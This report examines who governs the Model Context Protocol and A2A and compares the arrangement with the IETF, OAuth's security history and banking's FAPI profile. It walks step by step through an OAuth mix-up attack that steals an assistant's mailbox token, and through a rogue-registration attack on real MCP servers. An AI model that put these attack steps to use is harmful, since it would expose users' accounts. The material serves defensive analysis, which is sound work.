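The AAIF had 18 gold members at its launch. The CNCF's formula would have given them three board seats, and PyTorch's would have given them six. The CNCF also has an advisory body for "end users", organisations that run the software but do not sell it, which would include the office worker's employer. The AAIF has no equivalent.

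The cap has an odd effect on A2A. Five of the eight companies on its steering committee (Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow) are gold members of the AAIF. Together they can outvote the other three, Google, Microsoft and AWS, on what A2A requires. But all gold members share one representative on the foundation's board, currently from Shopify, and the five can't upgrade because no platinum places are for sale.

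For its first three years, the charter also gives vetoes to platinum members that contributed projects, which Bucknall and colleagues identify as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Any of the three can block a change to the charter, a new rule or policy, a higher platinum cap or the admission of another project. Anthropic could keep a rival to MCP out of the foundation until about the end of 2028. It did not keep A2A out, but A2A does a different job from MCP.

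The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sets the foundation's budget and strategy, and its technical committee reviews projects that want to join. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that the Linux Foundation supplies the legal and operational structure without dictating technical direction. The AAIF also runs working groups, including one on security and privacy, that send proposals to the board and the technical committee. If such a group wanted MCP clients to suspend altered tools, its proposal would still have to become a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) and win the core maintainers' approval.

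The AAIF could have some influence through its conditions for hosting a project, which its chief technology officer sets out in *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026). Projects move through three phases, and at each one the foundation judges their adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. A new "Sandbox" phase gives early-stage projects basic infrastructure but no funding, marketing or scanning. Security is not one of the three criteria. Adding it would let the AAIF press for better protection without voting on the wording of any protocol. However, a threat to expel MCP would not be very credible, since MCP is the main reason many members joined.

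Some of MCP's maintainers also sit on the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an MCP lead maintainer chairs the committee and a core maintainer co-chairs it. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists Nick Cooper of OpenAI, another core maintainer, who also sits on the technical committee. If the foundation set a security condition for MCP, some of the people who wrote the specification would also judge whether MCP met it.

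### Who can hold the maintainers to account?

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues argued that this gives very few people a great deal of authority. They do not accuse anyone of abusing it, but they worry that lead maintainers could steer MCP towards their employer's models, block a feature that helps a competitor, or reject a security measure their employer doesn't want. At the IETF, by contrast, randomly chosen contributors appoint most of the leaders, and a similar group can recall them.

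Bucknall and colleagues use three terms from political science. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process is transparent and the people running it are answerable. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions serve the people affected. MCP gains input legitimacy by taking proposals from anyone, while the AAIF loses it through its platinum cap and its distribution of seats. MCP gains throughput legitimacy by working in the open but loses some because nobody outside can remove its leaders. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge output legitimacy, which is the part most users would care about in a security rule.

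Their claim that only two people can decide to make MCP's governance more accountable is too strong. Two people can block that change, but on the count above, those two would need at least four colleagues to make it.

The contributor ladder justifies keeping the core group small on the grounds that a protocol growing this fast needs a few people with a consistent idea of where it is going. That is a decent argument for a small group, but it does not explain why two members should serve for life. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the last word, but a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes contributors elect a steering committee of seven for two-year terms. A2A is a rougher comparison because it is less widely used than MCP, but its committee of competing companies produced a stable first version within a year of the launch. Bucknall and colleagues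 also observe that, apart from the AAIF's three-year vetoes, nothing in these arrangements has an end date. If power is concentrated to handle a period of rapid growth, the rules could state when that period ends.

Critics can also leave, because the licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete with MCP at its present size, especially as the companies most able to back one already support MCP through the AAIF. The right to fork is also more useful to large companies than to others. If Microsoft or OpenAI changed the protocol in its own products, server developers would have to take notice, so either company could use the threat of doing so in an argument over a security rule. If the developer of a single mail server forked MCP, no assistant would support the new protocol. Forking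 is no use to the office worker, who may never have heard of MCP.

Personal membership is a better safeguard than Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. If an A2A representative votes for a login rule that will cost their company money, the company can appoint somebody else before the next meeting. An employer cannot replace an MCP core maintainer, though it can still reassign or dismiss the person as an employee. However, MCP does not limit how many core maintainers may come from one company, whereas A2A allows each company no more than one vote. MCP could combine the two protections by keeping personal seats and capping the number that one company's employees may hold.

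Bucknall and colleagues themselves suggest that concentrated power might be good for security, because leaders who cared about security could put it first without waiting for hundreds of companies to agree. MCP's record gives this some support. Delimarsky co-authored the authorization specification before becoming a lead maintainer, and the July release contained six changes to authorization. But SEP-2468 went through the ordinary process and spent most of its time waiting for a release date, so it is not evidence that the veto or the lifetime appointments made anything faster. In the dispute over local servers, the people who could change the SDK believed that its behaviour was already right. OX Security had no independent body to appeal to, because the AAIF's board does not decide such questions.

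Even if lead maintainers could be removed, they could still act quickly from day to day. A rule like PyTorch's would keep their veto but give the core maintainers a remedy if a lead maintainer repeatedly used it to block security measures that most core maintainers wanted. MCP could adopt such a rule with one amendment, which Soria Parra or Delimarsky would have to propose.

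## Would a standards body do better?

If the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had been responsible for MCP, OX Security could have appealed to people who had not made the original decision. Anyone who thinks an IETF working group has made the wrong technical choice can complain to the group's chairs, then to the area director who supervises them, then to the whole steering group, and finally to a separate council, the Internet Architecture Board. OX might still have lost, because it wanted a change to an SDK, and the IETF writes documents about protocols and leaves the code to others.

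### How the IETF makes a rule

The IETF has no membership. Anyone can join a mailing list discussion or post an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its authors renew it. People take part as individuals, though employers usually pay for their time. A working group that adopts a draft revises it by email and at three meetings a year. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a board of about fifteen area directors, then asks for public comments and decides whether to publish the result as an RFC, one of the IETF's numbered documents.

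The chairs of IETF working groups judge whether the group has reached rough consensus. They don't hold votes, because a company could win one by sending more staff. The term comes from the internet engineer David Clark's 1992 motto, "Rough consensus and running code", which the IETF still uses to explain itself. Support from 51% of a group is not enough under the IETF's 1998 procedures, which *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz and Bradner, 2024) proposed to replace. Pete Resnick's 2014 guidance tells chairs to weigh objections instead of counting supporters, so five people who have found a flaw that nobody has answered can outweigh a hundred supporters.

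At the IETF, running code is more a custom than a requirement. The IETF's highest grade of standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together, but most documents stop at a lower grade, which usually requires none. MCP is stricter here because it has conformance tests.

Every RFC must have a section on security considerations. Under guidelines from 2003, that section should describe which attacks the protocol resists, which it does not, and which are out of scope. Any area director can hold up a document over an unresolved concern. But the guidelines assume that the attacker controls the network and that the programs at each end have not been compromised. Prompt injection breaks that assumption, because the attacker works through the agent itself. The IETF's reviewers are therefore probably better at finding a weak token than a way to poison a tool description.

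Ten volunteers, drawn by lot from recent participants, appoint the area directors, usually for two years. The draw uses public numbers such as lottery results, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and no employer may have more than two of the ten places. Without that limit, if 40 of 200 volunteers worked for one company, it would get two places on average, but three or more in about a third of draws. To remove a leader mid-term, 20 eligible participants must sign a petition, with no more than two from any one employer. Another committee drawn by lot then decides, and removal requires three-quarters of its votes.

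### Who takes part

People can often attend IETF meetings remotely for free. *IETF Chair & IESG Report* (Danyliw, 2026) lists 1,692 registrations for the March 2026 meeting, 23% of them from newcomers. Just over half of all registrations were remote, and the IETF waived the fee for 450 of the 883 remote participants.

Having an influence takes more work, because someone has to write drafts and defend them for years. Stephen McQuistin and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the median time from first draft to RFC had risen from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020. Few people can keep that up without an employer's support. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who studied the IETF from the inside, argued in 2023 that its combative style also drives people away, even though the formal rules exclude nobody. The cap on places per employer suggests that the IETF sees a risk that large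 companies will take over.

In July 2026, eight people presented the case for a new IETF working group on agent protocols. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, which make the assistants that many MCP servers are built for. MCP's core maintainers all work for the AAIF's platinum members, so handing the protocol to the IETF might have replaced one narrow group with another that had different products to sell. However, the eight still had to persuade a room of 368 people, and they failed to do so on the scope of the work.

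### What the IETF has done about agents

The effort began with a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, attended by 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). A draft charter was ready by January. Raggett (2026) told a web standards mailing list that the draft included a protocol for collaboration between agents, with A2A as the expected starting point.

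On 18 March the IETF held a session called CATALIST in Shenzhen. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, participants were to coordinate by surveying the work on agents at other bodies, including the Linux Foundation, and identifying what the IETF could take on. The organisers did not intend the session to form a working group.

The July meeting in Vienna had five "birds of a feather" sessions, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* defines as initial discussions of a topic. Three were about agents. The organisers of one, agentproto, wanted a working group. They had moved away from designing an agent protocol and instead proposed a layer between MCP or A2A and the underlying network connection, to keep track of long conversations involving several agents. In their example, a traveller tells an assistant to cancel the hotel but keep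 the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps several steps away, without waiting for a large file to finish sending. The chairs told attendees that they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them.

The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these counts:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
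|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
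| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The trade site Forkast reported that participants "voted 154-51 to charter" the group, but the chairs marked the results as not binding, and only the IESG can charter a working group. It does so by formal announcement. For example, the IESG's *WG Action* (2025) created Web Bot Auth, a group working on how automated visitors to websites can prove who they are. The answers also look contradictory, since most people wanted a group with "this charter" and most thought its scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, suggested that some people had taken "correct" to mean "complete". Another plausible explanation is that they wanted the IETF to do something about agents and expected to rewrite the charter.

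The last row should worry the organisers most. Only 42 people said they would implement the protocols, less than a third of the number willing to write or review documents. The chairs added that question during the session, and many people who attend such meetings don't write product code. The count may therefore understate interest, but it is still low for an organisation that values running code.

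Several speakers doubted that agent developers needed the new layer. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on it when their protocols already handled sessions and context at scale. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next MCP specification, then days from release, would remove sessions from the protocol. Mark Nottingham asked why the programs at each end could not do the new layer's job.

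The speakers disagreed about whether security problems were a reason for the IETF to wait. Stephen Farrell thought the authorization information that agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He wanted the IETF to wait until others had built a working example. Cullen Jennings, a presenter from Cisco, agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but he saw this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, because of its rigour. Waiting would keep the IETF from standardising an untested design, but it would also leave the first design to the companies already selling agents.

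The chairs left the scope for discussion on a new mailing list. It is unclear whether the IESG has since approved the group. Two later documents, a charter from October and an agenda from November, mention agentproto as related work, but neither shows that it has a charter.

The October charter belongs to a different group, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reported that DAWN's own July session ended without a charter. The IESG began reviewing one by 28 August and had approved it by 22 October. DAWN therefore needed about three months to get permission to start, almost as long as SEP-2468 took from proposal to release. Under its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), the group will standardise how a client finds an agent and learns basic public facts about it, such as how to reach it.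 The charter excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. DAWN's work might help the office worker's assistant find the mail company's agent, but the assistant would need some other way to decide whether to rely on it.

At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, a session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) discussed the records that agents leave behind. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and use cases ranging from an individual user to a company setting up cloud services. It included half an hour on the scope and charter of a possible group, and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. A common audit record would fill one of the gaps the NSA found in MCP, but the IETF's work on one is at an early stage.

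Individual drafts are further along. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the July session, listed drafts on authenticating agents, authorising particular operations and carrying MCP over a newer kind of connection. In *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, Yao and Liu (2026) proposed a layered plan for the whole field. In July Kathleen Moriarty said people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents and mentioned competing proposals to deal with that, including one from Dick Hardt. Hardt's design, AAuth, groups many interactions under a "mission", the goal the user originally set. Ted Hardie wanted to keep the token that links a request to a mission separate from the one that permits an action. Otherwise an agent might treat being part of a holiday booking as permission to charge the card. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so these drafts don't show that the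 IETF agrees with what they propose.

### What the other bodies are doing

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, identity standards consultant Flanagan (2026) lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU among the many organisations working on parts of AI, and finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Five of the bodies differ a good deal in who makes decisions and in how much they can require in their documents.

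| Body | Who decides | Work that bears on agents | Force of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C, which writes web standards | Member organisations, by consensus where possible | Open community groups on an agent protocol and on WebMCP, a way for web pages to offer tools to agents | A community group's report is not a W3C standard; full standards depend on browser makers |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Governments, with companies taking part | Study groups on networks and security | Voluntary unless a country writes them into law |
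| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Standards on AI terms and on how organisations manage AI | Auditors can certify a company's AI management, but this does not cover agent messages |
| OpenID Foundation | Members vote on final specifications | A community group on AI identity, which published a white paper in October 2025 | Developers can certify products against its specifications; the white paper sets no requirements |
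| OASIS | Members, or the sponsors of a project | Hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, which wrote one of the lists of MCP threats | The coalition's work is guidance |

The W3C group on an agent protocol was already meeting in November 2025, well before CATALIST, but developers of MCP servers don't have to follow what it writes. They don't have to follow an RFC either, unless a browser maker, a large customer or a regulator insists on it.

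A foundation can also obtain a formal standard without giving up its own process. The Linux Foundation did this with SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which ISO and IEC published as an international standard in 2021. The same route might suit MCP if government buyers wanted a formal standard to cite, but it would not stop a lead maintainer from vetoing a security rule.

### Are formal bodies too slow?

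The usual evidence that standards bodies are slow is OSI (Open Systems Interconnection), a family of network standards that ISO began work on in 1977. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984, but many of the protocols for its layers came later. Governments supported OSI, and in 1988 the United States announced that its agencies would have to ask for it when buying networks from August 1990. But the rival protocols, TCP/IP, had been running across the research network ARPANET since January 1983 and came with a popular version of the Unix operating system, so buyers could have a working network immediately instead of waiting for OSI products. The US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

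This is poor evidence against the IETF, which was on the winning side. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, then a small council that largely picked its own members, proposed basing the next version of the internet protocol on an OSI design. IETF participants revolted, and Clark coined the IETF's motto in a talk at their next meeting. They then took away the board's power to approve standards and created the committees drawn by lot. The internet kept running throughout, and MCP's maintainers could likewise change how the project chooses its leaders without interrupting anyone's service.

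The comparison with OSI fails in other ways too. OSI's committees wrote standards for products that hardly anyone had built yet, whereas a body that took over MCP would inherit thousands of working servers. The US Defense Department also funded TCP/IP and ordered ARPANET's users to switch to it, so speed was not the only reason it won. Security was not a reason, since TCP/IP's designers had put it off. The outcome is much stronger evidence about which kind of process gets a protocol adopted than about which kind writes good security rules.

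QUIC is a closer match for MCP. Google designed the protocol to speed up connections and was already using it in Chrome when the IETF formed a QUIC working group in 2016. The group published the standard four and a half years later, in May 2021. Participants replaced Google's encryption design with TLS 1.3, the IETF's standard, which many outside researchers had analysed. Google kept running its own version while the group worked, because it controlled both the browser and many servers.

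A rule suspending altered tools would probably take less time than QUIC, because the QUIC group redesigned a whole protocol. At QUIC's pace, the rule would arrive in 2031. The IETF took between one and two years on the issuer field that MCP adopted in July. MCP's maintainers can still act faster when they agree that a rule is needed. The IETF's slower process is more valuable where a mistake would be hard to undo, or where the maintainers do not accept that they have a problem.

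### Identity from one body, messages from another

X.509, a format for digital certificates, appeared in 1988 as part of OSI's directory standards. It has outlasted the network it was meant to serve and is still in use on almost every phone, and browsers rely on it to check that a website is genuine. This is only one case, but there is reason to expect others, because many applications need to establish who is making a request, and that need changes less from year to year than the applications do.

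A division like this already partly exists. MCP and A2A both use OAuth, which the IETF maintains, and the two protocols' own maintainers decide the rest. The organisers of agentproto accepted the same division in an early version of their request, leaving any changes to OAuth to the OAuth working group. They did the same for WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), which works on how a running program proves its identity.

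The arrangement would help most when one task uses both protocols. Suppose the office worker's assistant uses A2A to hand the search for the landlord's email to a second agent, which opens the mailbox through MCP. If each protocol had its own way of stating whose mailbox it is and that the permission is read-only, the second agent would have to translate between them and could lose the read-only limit. A common standard, which neither project can set alone, could carry both facts from the first agent to the mail server.

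Setting these rules is also a job for people with long experience of privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed at the November meeting how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. If every request carried a lasting identifier instead, services could link the requests. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out, details that no airline needs in full.

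The weakness of the arrangement is that no group is responsible for some problems. DAWN leaves identity to others, and agentproto's organisers wanted to leave it to OAuth and WIMSE. According to the IETF minutes, Naveed Ihsanullah told the July session that those groups deal with credentials that expire, but an auditor may need to know months later who was responsible for an agent. Ihsanullah asked which group would take that on. The draft charter also put the "behavioral security" of agents out of scope, over Altanai Bisht's objection, which would have left prompt injection to the makers of hosts and models.

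The IETF also cannot make anyone use its standards. It could publish an excellent standard for agent identity, and MCP's maintainers could still mark it SHOULD, or leave authorization optional as they do now. They would also keep full control of the rules on consent to tool calls and changes after approval. For those rules, the most useful parts of the IETF to copy are its appeals and recall procedures, which the AAIF's projects could adopt without moving any specifications to the IETF.

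## What does OAuth show about leaving security optional?

MCP and A2A both rely on OAuth for logins. The IETF published OAuth 2.0, the version in general use, in October 2012 and left many security decisions to implementers. Its OAuth working group was still closing the resulting gaps in January 2025. When MCP's maintainers adopted OAuth two months later, they could learn from more than twelve years of others' mistakes.

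### One login, step by step

In the mailbox example, the office worker is the user, the assistant is the application, and the mail company's MCP server is the protected service. An authorization server, which the mail company may run itself or rent from another firm, logs the worker in and issues tokens. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the login works like this:

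1. The assistant sends the mail server a request without a token. The mail server refuses it and replies with the location of a file that names its authorization server.
2. The assistant obtains a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server.
3. The assistant generates a random secret and calculates a hash of it, a short code from which nobody can work back to the secret. It then opens the worker's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the permission the assistant wants (reading mail), the hash, and a callback address to which the browser should return.
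4. The worker logs in and approves.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with an authorization code that works once.
6. The assistant sends the code and the secret directly to the authorization server. The authorization server hashes the secret, checks that the result matches the hash from step 3, and returns a token.
7. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server, and that it permits the action.

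The browser gives the assistant a code to exchange for the token, rather than the token itself, because browsers can leak data. The code can also leak, into the browsing history or to another app that has claimed the same callback address. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) requires a secret along with the code, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. OAuth 2.0 did not have this check in 2012.

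### From protocol to framework

OAuth 1.0 made applications sign every request with a secret, so a thief who copied one request could not make new ones. Many developers found the signatures hard to get right. OAuth 2.0 dropped them and relied on TLS, which encrypts the connection. Without signatures, anyone who held a token could use it.

OAuth 2.0 offered several ways to get a token. In the implicit grant, the authorization server put the token straight into the browser's address bar. In the password grant, the user typed a password into the application, which OAuth was supposed to avoid. The standard left implementers to decide what a token looks like and how an application registers. Late in the process, the working group changed the title from "protocol" to "framework". The finished text includes a prediction that it is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

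Eran Hammer, the editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in June 2012 after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and took his name off the document. Hammer (2012) could not point to a single cause for resigning and called it "death by a thousand cuts". *OAuth 2.0 leader resigns, says standard is 'bad'* (2012) reported that he found OAuth 2.0, compared with OAuth 1.0, "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure". In *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, Carvalho (2012) forwarded to a web standards list a passage with one of the security objections, that the group had removed all signatures and left TLS as the only protection.

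A former project manager of the OAuth server at Yandex, the Russian internet company, made similar complaints in *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012). The manager pointed out that the standard neither fixed the addresses an application should call nor gave it a way to discover them, so code written for one company's login would need changes before it worked with another's.

Tschofenig (2012), who co-chaired the working group, replied on the IETF's mailing list that Hammer had left because the group disagreed with certain design decisions, particularly one about security. Tschofenig considered this nothing unusual and said that people who had never taken part were using it to bash the IETF. In another message in that discussion, Tschofenig argued that web developers should ideally use a library instead of writing OAuth code from the specification.

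The library argument, which is also the argument for safe SDK defaults, is good but limited. A careful library in the application can't fix an authorization server that accepts dangerous requests from everyone else.

Hammer also predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread anyway for lack of alternatives, according to Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*, and it did. The working group has since partly restored the protection that signatures gave. In 2020 and 2023 it standardised two methods of tying a token to a key that only the rightful application holds, and it now recommends using one of them. Under MCP's rules, clients still send ordinary tokens that work for anyone who copies them.

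### Thirteen years of repairs

Work on OAuth 2.0's weaknesses began before the standard was finished. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2011) drafted a catalogue of attacks and countermeasures in *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations*, which the IETF published as RFC 6819 in January 2013. Following its advice was optional. Twelve years later, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observed in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses, most of which the catalogue had already covered.

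PKCE followed in 2015 to protect mobile apps, because a malicious app could claim another app's callback address and receive its authorization codes. It was optional for other kinds of application, and many of their developers didn't use it.

In 2016 Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published a formal analysis of OAuth 2.0. They modeled browsers, servers and attackers as mathematical objects that exchange messages, then tried to prove that an attacker could never obtain somebody else's token. In the process they found four attacks. One was the mix-up attack, in which an application sends a login code to the wrong authorization server. Another group had described a version of this attack in 2015, for a login standard built on OAuth. Fett and colleagues also proved that OAuth 2.0 with their fixes was secure in their model.

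Naming the issuer in the response is a simple fix that stops the mix-up. The working group started a draft on it in 2016 but let the draft lapse. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, made the fix a standard, RFC 9207, in March 2022, six years after researchers had described the attack and proved the fix effective.

The 2025 best-practice document, RFC 9700, closed many of the original options:

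| What OAuth 2.0 allowed in 2012 | What the IETF recommended or required in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The application collects the user's password | MUST NOT |
| The token travels through the browser's address bar | SHOULD NOT, unless the application prevents the known attacks |
| The authorization server compares callback addresses with a pattern | It MUST require an exact match, apart from the port number for apps on the user's own device |
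| A stolen code works without a further secret | Applications that cannot keep a long-term secret MUST use PKCE, and all authorization servers MUST support it |
| The response does not name its issuer | An application that uses several authorization servers must have a defence against mix-ups |
| Anyone who copies a token can use it | Servers SHOULD tie tokens to the sender |

OAuth's rule on callback addresses shows how a little flexibility can cause a lot of trouble. Some authorization servers let an application register a wildcard pattern, such as "any page under this company's domain". If the server lets the wildcard match any run of characters, the pattern also matches an attacker's domain followed by the company's name. The authorization code then goes to the attacker. Comparing addresses character by character leaves much less room for error.

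Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues accept that following their advice may break some existing systems. The list of attacks has also kept growing, and by December 2025 Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues were drafting additions in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*. OAuth 2.1 is meant to add the later rules to the main standard and drop the implicit and password grants. It was still a draft when MCP's July 2026 release cited it.

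Good security advice has not been enough to make deployed OAuth systems safe. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 test of 100 OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the providers that supported PKCE, 43% accepted requests that omitted or weakened it.

### How finance narrowed the choices

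Banks that share account data with other companies' apps need stricter rules than OAuth 2.0 has. The OpenID Foundation wrote a profile for them called FAPI, originally short for Financial-grade API. A profile limits a standard's options to one safe combination that everyone must use. FAPI 2.0, which the foundation completed in 2025, requires PKCE, the issuer field and tokens tied to the sender. It also bans the password grant and requires login codes to expire within 60 seconds.

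The foundation also certifies products. A developer runs the foundation's test suite on its own system and submits the results with a signed declaration, and the foundation publishes the certificate. The tests that matter most for security send faulty requests, because an authorization server that accepts requests without PKCE still works for honest users, so normal use doesn't reveal the flaw. Brazil's open banking scheme requires participants to be certified, so a bank there can't treat the profile as optional.

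Researchers formally analysed FAPI in 2019, two years before its first version was final, so the working group could respond to the attacks they found before banks had to use the finished text. OAuth 2.0 had been in use for more than three years when researchers formally analysed it.

Self-certification covers only one configuration at one time and relies on an honest declaration. MCP also couldn't adopt all of FAPI. Banking schemes usually have known participants, and FAPI 2.0 accepts only applications that can keep a credential secret, which rules out a typical assistant installed on the office worker's laptop. MCP could more easily borrow the method than the profile itself, by fixing a short list of choices and then testing whether systems refuse what they should.

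### MCP's rules, version by version

MCP launched without any authorization rules, at a time when most servers ran on the user's own computer. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that authorization was often an afterthought in early deployments. The project's changelogs show how quickly the rules then grew:

| MCP version | Main change to authorization | Age of the underlying idea |
|---|---|---|
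| November 2024 | None; no authorization rules | |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, including PKCE | PKCE dates from 2015 |
| June 2025 | Clients must use resource indicators, which name the server a token is for | IETF standard from 2020 |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become a recommended way for clients to identify themselves | IETF working draft, adopted that year |
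| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer if the response names one; Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated | IETF standard from 2022 |

Resource indicators guard against a hostile MCP server using a token it receives to access another server. If the worker's token for a parcel tracker also worked at the mail server, the tracker's operator could read the worker's mail. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2025) gives this kind of theft as the reason for the change.

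The other big change concerns step 2 of the login, where the client gets its ID. On the ordinary web, a developer registers an application by hand with each company whose accounts it will use. That doesn't work for MCP, because the maker of an assistant can't know which servers its users will add. The March 2025 version therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends the authorization server its name and callback address and automatically gets an ID back. Anyone, including an attacker, can send this request.

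With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is the web address of a file that its maker publishes, listing the client's name and permitted callback addresses. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the callback address in the request is on the list. An attacker can copy the assistant's name but can't add a callback address to a file on the assistant maker's domain. Parecki (2025), a longtime OAuth contributor at the IETF who worked with MCP's maintainers on the November release, listed this as one of its two most exciting changes.

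The maintainers adopted the method while the IETF was still working on it, and implementers already have to adapt. The changes collected for Model Context Protocol since July include a move to a later IETF draft, which implementations of the method MUST follow.

The July 2026 version of MCP still makes authorization OPTIONAL, and only recommends (SHOULD) that remote servers using it follow MCP's authorization rules. Making it optional is reasonable for a server that reports the weather to anyone, which has nothing to protect, or a local server, which can take its credentials from the computer it runs on. But the same rule allows a server full of customer records to run without a login.

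### A mix-up attack on the mailbox

Suppose the worker adds a parcel-tracking server from an unknown developer, and an attacker controls the authorization server that server points to. The assistant uses the same callback address for every login.

1. The assistant records that it is logging in with the parcel tracker's authorization server and opens the browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately forwards the browser to the mail company's authorization server. It keeps the assistant's callback address and PKCE hash but asks for access to mail.
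3. The worker sees the mail company's genuine login page, which names the assistant, and approves.
4. The mail company's authorization server sends a code to the assistant's callback address.
5. The assistant has only one login in progress, the one with the parcel tracker, so it sends the code and the secret to the attacker's server.
6. The attacker presents both to the mail company's authorization server and receives a token for the mailbox.

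A careful worker might wonder why a parcel tracker needs a mail login, although many services let people sign in with a mail account. Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* presents a version that is harder to spot, in which the attacker's authorization server has a name that looks like the genuine one, so the user gets exactly the page they expected.

PKCE doesn't help, because the assistant hands over the secret. Model Context Protocol explains that resource indicators don't help either when the attacker intercepts the request before it reaches the honest authorization server. The attacker can then change which server the request names.

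With the issuer check, the code in step 4 arrives with the mail company's name attached. The assistant compares that name with the one it recorded in step 1, finds that they differ, and must stop before sending the code anywhere.

MCP says an authorization server SHOULD include its name, the issuer, in its response, but the attack still works if the mail company's server leaves it out. Under the July rules, a client rejects a response without an issuer only if the authorization server it chose has advertised that it includes one. In a mix-up, the client has chosen the attacker's server, which will not advertise this, so the client accepts the response.

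Lauber proposed SHOULD because not every authorization server sends the field yet. The IETF's best-practice document also permits a different defence, a separate callback address for each authorization server. This works poorly for MCP because a Client ID Metadata Document is a fixed file that can't list an address for every authorization server an assistant may connect to. Using these documents to solve the registration problem therefore made MCP more dependent on the issuer check.

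MCP's delay in requiring the issuer check is harder to justify. Since January 2025, the IETF had required some defence against mix-up attacks for any application that uses several authorization servers, as most assistants that support MCP do. MCP's specification did not require the check until eighteen months later, although MCP's post on the release candidate described it as low-cost.

### What a test of real servers found

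Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, of which 7,973 answered an MCP handshake. About 41% of those offered their tools without any login, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anybody query a company's customer database of more than 5,000 records.

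They then looked for OAuth servers they could test from start to finish:

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised Dynamic Client Registration | 1,118 |
| After removing duplicates and servers that needed no login | 699 |
| After removing servers that failed, refused registration or restricted access | 126 |
| After removing servers whose login skipped the user | 119 |

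For each of the 119, the researchers logged in through a common code editor and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for missing protections, then sent altered requests to see what the authorization server would accept. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking anyone's data.

Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 of them (96.6%) had a flaw in registration. On 114 servers, an anonymous stranger could register any callback address. An attacker registers a client with their own callback address, then sends the worker a login link for that client. The worker sees the mail company's real login page and approves, and the code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret. The worker's best chance of noticing the attack is a consent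 page that shows where the code will go, but 72 of the servers didn't show this.

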